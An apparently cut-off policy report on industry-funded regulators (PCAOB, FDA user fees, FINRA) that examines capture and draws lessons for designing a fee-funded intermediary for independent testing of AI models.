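The effect of inspections is hard to measure within the United States, because the PCAOB inspects all the firms that regularly audit listed companies, which leaves no obvious comparison group. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux looked instead at foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments had refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so he could compare auditors open to inspection with those that were not.

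The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no detectable difference between the two groups before inspections began. This is fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits, though the countries that kept the PCAOB out may have changed in other ways over the same years. It doesn't show that the levy was necessary, since inspectors funded by an appropriation might have improved audits just as much.

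The best-known breach of the PCAOB's independence also had little to do with its budget. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. A second employee passed on more before she joined KPMG, and a third, who hoped for a job at the firm, leaked the plans for 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors could examine them. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and in 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

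Inspecting a sample of audits shows what the rest are like only if the firm doesn't know which ones will be inspected. The back-checks in Gujarat were unannounced for the same reason. KPMG learned which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect because it could offer the PCAOB's staff careers, and it didn't have to offer the PCAOB any money. The staff of an AI access intermediary would hold similar information, such as which dangerous abilities a research team planned to test for, and frontier developers would be among their most likely next employers. A levy would not solve this problem, so the intermediary would need rules on confidentiality and on moving between jobs.

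### The SEC's power over the PCAOB

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and must approve its standards and budget. Under the 2002 act, the SEC could remove a member only for wilfully breaking the rules or abusing the office, or for failing without good reason to enforce the rules against audit firms. The Free Enterprise Fund, a free-market advocacy group, challenged this arrangement together with a small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised.

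In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court agreed with them by five votes to four. The justices assumed that the President could remove an SEC commissioner only for cause, and the SEC could remove a PCAOB member only for cause. The majority held that these two layers together left the President too little control over people who exercise government power. It struck down the PCAOB members' protection and left the rest of the PCAOB, including the fee, unchanged.

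The case left the PCAOB's income intact but allowed the SEC to dismiss board members without giving a reason. In June 2021, the SEC removed the chairman, William Duhnke.

The SEC's control of the PCAOB's budget became more visible in 2025. That July the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he expected members' pay to come up in the SEC's review of the 2026 budget. In October the PCAOB's members proposed to cut their salaries by 20 per cent, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The SEC's passback letter followed in November. In December the members voted unanimously to cut the chair's salary by 52 per cent and the other members' salaries by 42 per cent. The decision was formally theirs, but the order of events suggests that the SEC was responsible for much of the increase over the cuts proposed in October.

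| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Accounting support fee | $374.9 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Chair's salary | $672,676 | about $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' salaries | $546,891 | about $317,000 | −42% |
| Staff at the end of the year | 864 | 817 (planned) | −5% |

The 2026 totals come from an SEC press release (2026), and the salaries and staff numbers come from Soyoung Ho's *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025). The fee that companies pay fell about twice as fast as the PCAOB's budget, so it is a poor guide to how much the PCAOB can do. The PCAOB spent about 6 per cent less than planned in 2025, and the leftover money may explain part of the gap.

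The levy has not kept the PCAOB out of federal budget politics either. Section 109 states that the fee is not public money, and the PCAOB doesn't need an appropriation to spend it. But the White House's Office of Management and Budget has determined that the PCAOB's budget is subject to sequestration, the automatic federal spending cuts that Congress introduced in 2011. In 2026 this prevented the PCAOB from spending 5.7 per cent of its budget, or $20.6 million.

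In 2026 the PCAOB could use the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025, and the SEC reduced the 2026 fee by the $2.2 million difference. Sequestration has therefore delayed spending more than it has reduced it. But officials applied a federal spending rule to money that Congress had explicitly set apart from federal funds, and anyone drafting a similar levy for AI should expect the same argument.

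### The case for control, and the case against it

Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, argues that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". He calls the SEC's oversight a check on the PCAOB's considerable power over audit firms and on the burdens it could impose. As a commissioner in 2007, he voted against the PCAOB's budget because of its salaries, arguing that if the SEC did not oversee them, nobody else could.

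Much of this is right. A company that considers the PCAOB wasteful can't take its money elsewhere, and Congress doesn't vote on the budget each year. Without the SEC, the PCAOB would set a compulsory charge and then decide how much of it to spend on its own members. One of those members, Christina Ho, said the PCAOB had underspent its budget by more than 7 per cent a year on average since 2018, although the budget had grown by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025. She voted for the cut but wanted a deeper one.

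Kara Stein, another member, defended the old approach to pay. The 2002 act lets the PCAOB offer salaries comparable to those in the private sector, which Stein considered essential for regulating a complex profession. The KPMG leak partly supports her, since it showed how attractive an audit firm's jobs can be to the people who inspect it. But it happened while the members were earning their full salaries, so high pay at the top did not prevent it. Most staff kept their pay in 2026, so the cut is less of a threat to inspections than it appears from the headline percentages.

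The overall cut was also smaller than it looks. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* puts the new budget 3.7 per cent below what the PCAOB expected to spend in 2025. Acting chairman George Botic said the PCAOB would still have enough to do its job well.

The stronger objection is that the SEC can use its control of the PCAOB's budget to influence how strictly the PCAOB supervises auditors. Atkins described the 2026 budget as a first step in "refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission", and he wanted the next strategic plan to reduce unnecessarily complex regulation. The SEC can also replace the people who propose the budget, so it can get its way without rejecting one.

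Eight days after it approved the budget, the SEC (2026) announced a new chairman and three new members. Botic was the only previous member to stay. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects, before he retired in 2019. Atkins praised the appointees for accepting lower pay and promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors".

The new leadership has since changed the PCAOB's direction. Logothetis asked staff to seek comments on which parts of a new quality-control standard for audit firms might be unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported a plan to close the office that represented investors within the PCAOB. The PCAOB's strategy for 2026 to 2030 directs enforcement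 towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, so careless audits that have not yet cost anyone money could receive less attention.

Enforcement had slowed before the cuts took effect. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 completed actions in 2025, 27 per cent fewer than in 2024 and the fewest since 2021. Of the 33 that concerned the conduct of an audit, about 24 came in the first half of the year and nine in the second, when the PCAOB had an acting chairman. Its approved budget was larger in 2025 than in 2024, so a shortage of money probably does not explain the drop. The numbers are small and cases take a long time to finish, but the pattern fits the view that the choice of leaders affects enforcement more than a budget cut of this size does.

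It is too early to call this capture. A retired EY partner may favour his old profession, or he may know better than most people where auditors cut corners. A government that wants lighter regulation can also choose regulators who agree with it without any audit firm asking it to. A decline in audit quality would settle the matter, but that evidence will take years to appear. The events of 2025 and 2026 do show that the PCAOB can lose control of its priorities while keeping its right to collect the fee.

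The PCAOB has since adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, about 3 per cent less than in 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). This budget also needs the SEC's approval.

Congress has come close to abolishing the PCAOB. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision in June after its parliamentarian advised that it did not belong in that kind of bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Her objection was procedural, so supporters of abolition can propose it again as an ordinary bill, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

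## Have user fees captured the US drug regulator?

The PCAOB gets most of its money from companies it does not inspect, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets much of its money from the companies whose new medicines it approves or rejects for sale in the United States. Every five years, the FDA negotiates with those companies over what it will do in return for the fees. Researchers have had an unusually good chance to find out whether the payments made the FDA's decisions worse, because the arrangement dates from 1992 and medicines that turn out to be unsafe leave a public record of warnings and withdrawals.

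### Fees in return for deadlines

The FDA's average drug review took 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The delay used up years of drug companies' patent protection, and organised patient groups wanted treatments sooner.

Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Companies pay fees, and the FDA uses the money to hire more reviewers and promises to answer most applications by a deadline. The deadline is counted from the day the company submits its application, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012), a study of these deadlines. The FDA has six months for a "priority" drug, which fills a gap in treatment or significantly improves on existing drugs. For a standard drug, it had 12 months until 1997 and has had 10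 since. It aims to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten.

No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, but missing them put at risk future fees and the tens of millions of dollars they would provide for staff. The FDA can also meet a deadline by turning a drug down, which sends the work back to the company.

The current rates come from FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

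| Fee | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that needs no clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Yearly programme fee for each approved product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Companies pay the programme fee on each strength of a drug, up to five per approved application, so a company that sells one drug in six strengths owes about $2.1 million a year. It owes this even in a year when it asks the FDA for nothing, so the fee works much like a levy. Programme fees raise 80 per cent of the money and application fees 20 per cent, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask for a waiver on its first application.

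RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that the FDA's base revenue from these fees for 2027 is $1.52 billion before inflation and other adjustments, almost 6 per cent more than in 2026. The individual rates still fell. Lachman Consultants suggest that the number of paying applications has recovered, which spreads the total over more of them, or that staff cuts reduced the FDA's costs.

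User fees now pay for a large part of drug review. In fiscal year 2006 they made up 42.5 per cent of the FDA drug centre's budget, according to a National Academies report. In 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs, and by 2014 more than 60 per cent of the centre's review spending, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014). These figures don't all measure the same budget, so they are only a rough guide to the trend.

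### The funding floor and the five-year expiry

Congress intended the fees to add to the FDA's appropriation without replacing it. Under a rule known as the trigger, the FDA can collect fees only if Congress keeps the appropriation at or above a set baseline (American Action Forum, *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*). If the baseline were $200 million and Congress voted only $190 million, the FDA would lose its right to collect the fees as well as the $10 million in tax money.

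The trigger protects the baseline but doesn't limit the growth of fees above it, so fees can supply a larger share of the budget each year. The PCAOB has no appropriation, so a trigger could not protect it in this way.

The FDA's right to collect fees also expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022, and it now runs until 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out the FDA's deadlines and other promises. Congress then passes a law to put the agreement into effect. According to Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026), legislators treat this law as one they must pass because the FDA depends on the money, and they often add other reforms to it.

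The FDA opened the next renewal process with a public meeting in July 2025. Negotiators then held 127 sessions, as Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026*, and the FDA published the proposed letter in August 2026. It held another public meeting on 16 September and set a 16 October deadline for comments. The final version is due in Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

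The proposal keeps the main review deadlines. It would let the FDA extend a deadline once to consider a company's response to problems found in a factory inspection (Mondaq, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Other changes, which need new legislation, include lower fees for companies that run trials in the United States and a new fee for some applications to extend a drug's uses.

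### What the money buys

Companies could influence the FDA through the fees, the deadlines attached to them, or the negotiations over both. Each route needs a different remedy. Congress could replace the fees with tax money and keep the deadlines, or keep the fees and exclude the industry from the negotiations.

A company cannot pay for a favourable decision. It owes the fee when it submits its application, and the FDA keeps the fee whether it approves or rejects the drug. The FDA refunds 75 per cent if it refuses to accept the application for review, and may refund some of the fee if the company withdraws before the reviewers have done much work.

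Approving another product adds little to the FDA's income, although each approved product brings in about $417,000 a year in programme fees. The FDA sets its rates to reach a revenue target, so an extra product on the market mostly lowers the rate for the others. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the fee "buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers" but does not buy approval.

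The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. It could stay above the 10-month deadline because some drugs need more than one round of review. In *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA*, Olson attributes a 50 per cent increase in review speed to the fees.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, makes the same case in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*. It compares an average approval time of more than 29 months in 1992 with current medians of 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because a few very slow reviews raise an average much more than a median. The Chamber also notes that 70 per cent of new medicines were approved abroad first in 1992, whereas about 70 per cent are now approved first in the United States.

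The fees may have influenced which work the FDA did more than they influenced individual decisions. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, wrote the National Academies report. The committee found that the drug centre had expanded mostly to shorten reviews and improve related work, such as meetings with companies, while limited resources could delay the detection of risks in drugs already on sale. It wanted the FDA to have more money, preferably from general taxation rather than fees.

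Congress has since corrected part of this imbalance. The fees now also support work on drugs after approval, according to Holland & Knight. But the FDA has not become less dependent on industry money. RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees* reports that user fees of all kinds supplied about half of the agency's budget in 2025.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The best-known evidence that the bargain did harm concerns the deadlines. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. About 14 per cent of the deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, compared with 3 per cent of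 the others.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times were a small and unusual comparison group.

Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives his corrected figures as 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5 per cent of the 226 others. The ratio of the two rates fell from almost five to about three.

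Those percentages represent about 13 deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few corrections could change the result noticeably. The FDA's objection about timing also doesn't fit the corrected data, in which only 28 per cent of the drugs were deadline approvals. The two sides must have classified many drugs differently, so they disagreed about more than a few missing warnings.

Carpenter and colleagues used a larger dataset in their 2012 study. They first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting.

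For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Drugs submitted before 1992 showed no such peak. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it to 10 months. The peak moved with the deadline, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused it.

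The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 new drugs from the period after the act. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. An odds ratio above 1 means the event was more common among deadline drugs. The ranges below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

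| Later event | Odds ratio | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| End of sales of one form of the drug | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 5 in 100 of the other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15 in 100 deadline drugs did. The estimate for withdrawals is larger but extremely uncertain, because few drugs were withdrawn. The result for discontinued forms could be due to chance. Deadline drugs also had about 70 per cent more safety alerts.

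Rushed work at the end of a review could explain these results. The FDA usually settles the wording of a drug's label late, and FDA staff complained in a 2003 survey by government inspectors that they had to hurry. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before one of the FDA's committees of outside advisers. Drugs approved just before the deadline may have missed this step more often than other drugs, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

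Another possibility is that reviewers took longer over drugs with doubtful safety records, which would have caused problems on any schedule. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching deadline drugs with similar drugs, including some approved at a comparable point in their reviews before deadlines existed, and the link remained. But they could match only on observable factors, and reviewers' private doubts are hard to observe. The results make rushed decisions a plausible cause but don't prove it.

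The study also covers a period when the FDA followed its deadlines strictly. The agency began following them less strictly in the spring of 2008, so the effect may be smaller now.

### Whether drugs became less safe overall

Unsafe approvals just before deadlines don't prove that PDUFA made drugs less safe overall. The extra reviewers may have caught problems that the FDA would have missed in 1990, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

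Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) found that about the same proportion of new drugs was withdrawn from the market before and after the act. This is reassuring, but withdrawals are too rare to reveal a moderate change in risk. Counting withdrawals also misses drugs that stay on sale with a severe warning.

Wolfe (2014), writing in the BMJ, discussed a later study that counted black-box warnings as well as withdrawals and found that the two had increased since 1992. That is a better measure of harm, but doctors and regulators also became better at detecting side effects over those decades, which could explain some of the increase.

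In *Pharmaceutical Policy Change and the Safety of New Drugs* (2002), the economist Mary Olson linked the shorter reviews of the early 1990s to more drug reactions that led to death or a hospital stay. Her *The risk we bear* (2008) extended this work to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. Drugs that had faster reviews still had more reports of serious reactions after she adjusted for how many people took each drug, their age and sex, how ill they were, how novel the drug was, and whether it had gone on sale abroad first.

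Her 2008 study also helps separate the effect of review speed from that of the funding source. Once she accounted for speed, whether a drug had gone through the user-fee system made little difference to reported reactions. If she is right, tax-funded reviewers working at the same speed would have approved drugs with much the same risks. Replacing fees with an appropriation would then do little for safety unless the FDA also slowed its reviews.

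These studies rely on reports from doctors and companies, who submit only some of the reactions they see and can't always tell whether the drug caused them. Some of the risk may also come from being the first country to use a drug. When other countries approved most new medicines first, American regulators could learn from what happened there.

Slow reviews harm patients too, by delaying drugs they need. Tomas Philipson, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated that faster approvals created $11 billion to $13 billion in drug sales, according to The Pink Sheet's *Increased Approval Speed Under User Fee System Created $11 Bil.-$13 Bil. In Sales*. Those sales explain why companies accept the fees, but they are a poor measure of health. Philipson and colleagues (2008) therefore also compared the health gains from earlier access with the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons,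 and concluded that patients had gained overall.

This conclusion is compatible with Olson's, because faster review can cause more side effects and still save lives if the drugs treat serious diseases. But the people who benefit from early access are often not the people injured by poorly labelled drugs, so the net effect on all patients cannot determine how much risk the FDA should accept.

### Industry's seat at the negotiation

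The renewal negotiations give drug companies an influence that their fees alone would not. The FDA bargains directly with industry over its deadlines, meetings and staffing, and consults patient groups and other interested parties separately. The public can comment on the result, but only after the FDA and industry have spent more than a year negotiating it. In RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals, program enhancements in commitment letter*, an official of BIO, the biotechnology industry's association, calls the group "a lead industry negotiator".

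The latest round of fee negotiations shows the industry's bargaining power. The FDA wanted to charge companies a $10 million penalty for running a drug's first human trials overseas. By April 2026 the negotiators had replaced the penalty with a $2 million fee reduction for companies that ran those trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The August proposal still included a fee incentive for American trials. At 2027 rates, $2 million is about 43 per cent of a full application fee. If the FDA keeps the same revenue target, other companies will presumably have to cover the discount.

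This was a dispute over industrial policy, so it is weak evidence about drug safety. The penalty might also have been a bad idea. But a patient group probably could not have turned a $10 million charge into a discount.

Some of the industry's requests would probably help patients too. Under the proposed letter, the FDA would give companies feedback on a drug's label one to two months before the deadline. Companies want this because late surprises are expensive, but it should also reduce the last-minute label work that worried FDA staff. The letter also provides for an outside assessment of how the FDA conducts its first round of review.

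The FDA publishes minutes of the negotiations, which makes this influence easier to examine than private lobbying. RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* used them to report where the FDA and industry disagreed on subjects such as reserve funds and evidence from patients. The minutes show what the negotiators discussed, but not what patients might have asked for if they had taken part.

Recent officials have criticised the fees without trying to abolish them. At the opening meeting in July 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said he would like lower fees so that small companies and academics could apply more easily, but he gave priority to running the programme well. By November the Trump administration appeared to have set aside its "long-standing unease" with the fees, according to BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025). Makary left in the spring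 of 2026, and the negotiations continued.

Any administration would find it difficult to end the fees, because the FDA would need to replace more than $1.5 billion a year with tax money or lose many of its drug reviewers. FDA staff know when much of their funding will end, which gives Congress and the industry leverage over the agency as the expiry approaches. BioCentury expected that the White House or Congress might use the renewal as a bargaining chip.

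### How far this amounts to capture

Defenders of PDUFA have a good case that user fees paid for more staff and faster reviews without giving companies control over the regulator's decisions. Companies cannot withhold money after a rejection, reviews take much less time, and Berndt and colleagues found no rise in the proportion of drugs withdrawn. Olson's results suggest that the source of the money mattered little after accounting for review speed.

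Critics can accept almost all of this and still object to the arrangement. The FDA made measurable promises to the companies that paid it and hired people to keep them, but it made no comparable promise to patients that it would look for dangers after a drug went on sale. The companies then helped decide how the FDA's promises to them should change. In that sense industry influenced the FDA's priorities, even if no reviewer ever approved a bad drug to please a company.

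Capture, as defined earlier, requires a pattern of decisions that favour industry and harm the public. There is fairly strong evidence that the FDA leans towards industry's priorities. The evidence of harm is mixed, since the deadline studies and Olson's work support it but Philipson estimates an overall benefit. "Captured" is therefore too strong a word for the FDA. There is more evidence against the deadlines than against the fees, and the deadlines are the part of the bargain that an AI access intermediary would be most tempted to copy.

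### What an access intermediary could promise

An intermediary might charge researchers a fee and promise a decision within 30 days, or charge developers and promise to finish a test before a launch. Either promise would help justify the fee, and the FDA's experience suggests that fixing a shortage of reviewers is worth the money. Punishing the intermediary for lateness is risky, though, if nobody checks the quality of its work.

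Suppose an intermediary promises to decide 90 per cent of applications within 30 days. On day 28, a reviewer still has doubts about how an applicant would protect a model's secrets. If she approves the application, it counts as a success that month, and any leak might not appear until a year later. The next performance report will show the delay if she takes another two weeks. Carpenter and colleagues describe the same imbalance at the FDA, where missed deadlines were obvious but bad decisions were hard to measure.

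An intermediary could also meet the deadline by rejecting applications. Under pressure, it could turn away unfamiliar researchers because their applications take longer to check, and its speed figures would still look excellent. It should therefore report how many applicants it rejects and how many win on appeal, as well as how long its decisions take.

The reviewer should be able to extend a deadline once, with written reasons, without the intermediary losing money. The FDA's proposed extension after factory inspections is a narrow version of this. Someone independent should also re-examine a random sample of decisions, including enough from the last few days before a deadline to show whether those are worse. Unannounced back-checks served a similar purpose for pollution audits in Gujarat.

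Deadlines for testing developers' models need more care. The FDA has at least six months to review a new drug, counted from when the company submits its application. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an intermediary promised results by a launch date, the developer could shorten the test by providing the model late. Promising results a fixed number of working days after the testers have full access would remove that advantage, because providing the model late would also delay the report.

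The contract should also specify what happens if the testers run out of time. They could publish what they have and haven't tested, and refund the fee for the unfinished work. They shouldn't certify a model just because the deadline has arrived.

An intermediary would also need money for work that no paying customer requests, such as checking whether a model's safeguards still hold six months after release. If all its income came from turnaround fees, this work would be the first to suffer in a busy month, as drug safety monitoring did at the FDA. A levy or an appropriation could pay for it separately. A funding floor like PDUFA's could protect an appropriation, but only if the intermediary was already receiving that appropriation before it began to charge fees.

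American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* warns that the FDA can keep its new commitments only if it has enough experienced reviewers, and that recent turnover puts this at risk. A new intermediary would have the same problem, because it would start with few reviewers and developers could hire them away. It would do better to set a long review deadline at first and shorten it once it had records of how long careful reviews take.

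## What happens when financial firms fund their own supervisors?

A drug company unhappy with the FDA can't take its fee elsewhere, because no other agency can approve a drug for sale in the United States. American banks have long had more choice, since they can often switch supervisors, and take their supervision fees with them, by changing their legal form. Brokerage firms lack this option, but they elect part of the board of the body that supervises them. Comparing banks with brokers helps show whether industry money softens supervision in general, or only when an agency fears losing a particular firm.

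### How brokers pay for FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that supervises American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC oversees it. Broker-dealers that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA has about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered brokers.

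FINRA gets most of its money from member assessments. The amounts below, before $150 million in rebates to members, come from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) and *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026).

| Income | 2025 | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income assessment | $524.6 million | The firm's revenue in the previous year |
| Trading activity fee | Roughly $500 million | The firm's trading in covered securities |
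| Personnel assessment | $123.0 million | The firm's number of registered brokers |
| Registration and renewal fees | $101.7 million | Registrations of firms, brokers and branch offices |
| Contract services | $285.6 million | Work for stock exchanges and other regulators |
| Fines | $77.6 million | Penalties, including $3.4 million of improper gains that firms gave up |

Branch offices also pay a separate assessment, which raises less than any of the first four charges in the table.

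These sums are small for the industry as a whole. FINRA's member firms had combined revenue of $776.8 billion in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. Before rebates, FINRA's regulatory charges came to about 15 cents for every $100 of that revenue.

The PCAOB adopts a budget and then divides the cost among its payers. FINRA sets its rates in advance and receives whatever they yield, so its income rises and falls with the industry's. The gross income assessment brought in $198.4 million in 2021 and more than two and a half times as much in 2025, partly because firms' revenues nearly doubled and partly because FINRA raised its fees. FINRA then had more than it needed, so it gave back $50 million in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026.

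A slump would have the opposite effect, cutting FINRA's income just when more firms were likely to be in trouble. To protect itself, FINRA has a reserve of $2.3 billion, which it built mainly by selling its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. It aims to keep enough in reserve to cover at least a year's spending. That makes it much harder to defund than the old Public Oversight Board, whose accounting firms could stop its work by refusing to approve an invoice.

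### Where the fines go

A regulator that keeps the fines it collects has a reason to impose more of them. FINRA keeps its fines, but under restrictions. It assumes in its operating budget that it will collect none, sets no target for them, and doesn't consider them when setting staff pay. Its board or the board's finance committee must approve any use of the money separately from other spending.

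The policy allows four uses: one-off projects that improve oversight or help firms comply, education and training, projects needed to meet new legal or audit requirements, and topping up the reserve if it falls too low. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, qualifying spending was $84.9 million and fines were $74.2 million, so FINRA paid the remaining $10.7 million from reserves and surplus income. The largest item was $27.7 million for examination, investigation and disciplinary systems. Another $9 million went on helping member firms comply, including conferences and a support centre, and $8.8 million on training FINRA's own staff.

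The separation is incomplete. If FINRA had collected $5 million less in fines, it would have taken $5 million more from reserves or surplus income for the same projects, so fines still save it money. Congress removed this incentive to fine at the PCAOB by sending the fines to accounting students. But fines make up only about 4 per cent of FINRA's net revenue, and in 2025 it was returning money to its members, so it had little financial reason to look for offences.

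### Who sits on the board

FINRA says its 22-seat board has ten industry governors, 11 "public" governors and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, voting only for candidates from their own size group. Small firms, with up to 150 registered brokers, elect three, firms with 500 or more elect three, and those in between elect one. The board appoints the public governors and the other three industry governors. *FINRA Elects and Appoints Members to Its Board of Governors* records that the board once gave the seat reserved for investment companies to the head of the fund manager Vanguard.

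Electing governors by firm size stops the largest firms from using their number of brokers or share of the fees to win every seat. The by-laws also require public governors to outnumber industry governors, as FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* sets out. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer.

Public governors can have past business ties to the industry, though. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* complains that many of them arrived after long careers in the securities industry and that the board rarely includes people known mainly as investor advocates. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so its members have their own interest in a tougher FINRA. The complaint is still fair, because someone who spent thirty years at a brokerage firm will often see a new rule the way the firm does,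 and a rule about current business ties does little to change that.

FINRA's board approves every fee change. FINRA then has to file it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Under federal securities law, a fee change can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, although the SEC can suspend it within 60 days. Members influence their own charges through the board, but an individual firm can't refuse to pay.

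### Is FINRA captured?

The SEC reviews FINRA often, but the effects of those reviews have been hard to judge. GAO examines the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. At the time of GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021), the SEC had reviewed FINRA at least 69 times in three years, but those reviews lacked data on outcomes, according to Financial Planning's *Watchdog finds deficiencies in SEC's examinations of FINRA*.

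GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) found that the SEC had begun 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, on subjects such as conflicts of interest and the transparency of FINRA's governance. The SEC set new performance measures in 2022 and reported that it had met its goals. One goal concerned findings that FINRA agreed to correct, which measures cooperation more than investor protection. The public can't examine the findings because the SEC withheld the details, as Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* reports. The audits show that the SEC checks FINRA regularly, but they are weak evidence on whether FINRA favours its members.

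Research on individual brokers is more critical. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half lost their jobs after an offence, but many found work at another firm. FINRA can bar people from the industry, so the finding suggests it leaves too many repeat offenders in place. The study doesn't show that fees are the reason, since a tax-funded regulator might be just as reluctant to end someone's career.

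Investors can look up a broker's record on BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, but a broker can ask arbitrators in FINRA's dispute system to remove a customer's complaint. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who got complaints removed were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had been removing only false complaints, those brokers should have behaved about as well as anyone else. One probable cause is that customers who had already settled had no reason to object, so the arbitrators often heard only the broker's account.

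FINRA has responded to both problems. Since 2022 it has been able to require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside or accept other restrictions. In 2023 it tightened the process for removing complaints, so that most stand-alone requests now need a unanimous decision from three specially qualified arbitrators, and state regulators can oppose them. Some members disliked these changes, which counts against the idea that FINRA is simply captured by its members, but the changes came years after critics began to complain.

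FINRA's enforcement has weakened by one measure. It brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 per cent from 552 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The article describes a steady fall over the past decade. FINRA's income from fines rose from $66.0 million to $77.6 million over the same year, so it may have brought fewer but larger cases. It also expanded a programme that lets firms fix potential problems informally before a formal review.

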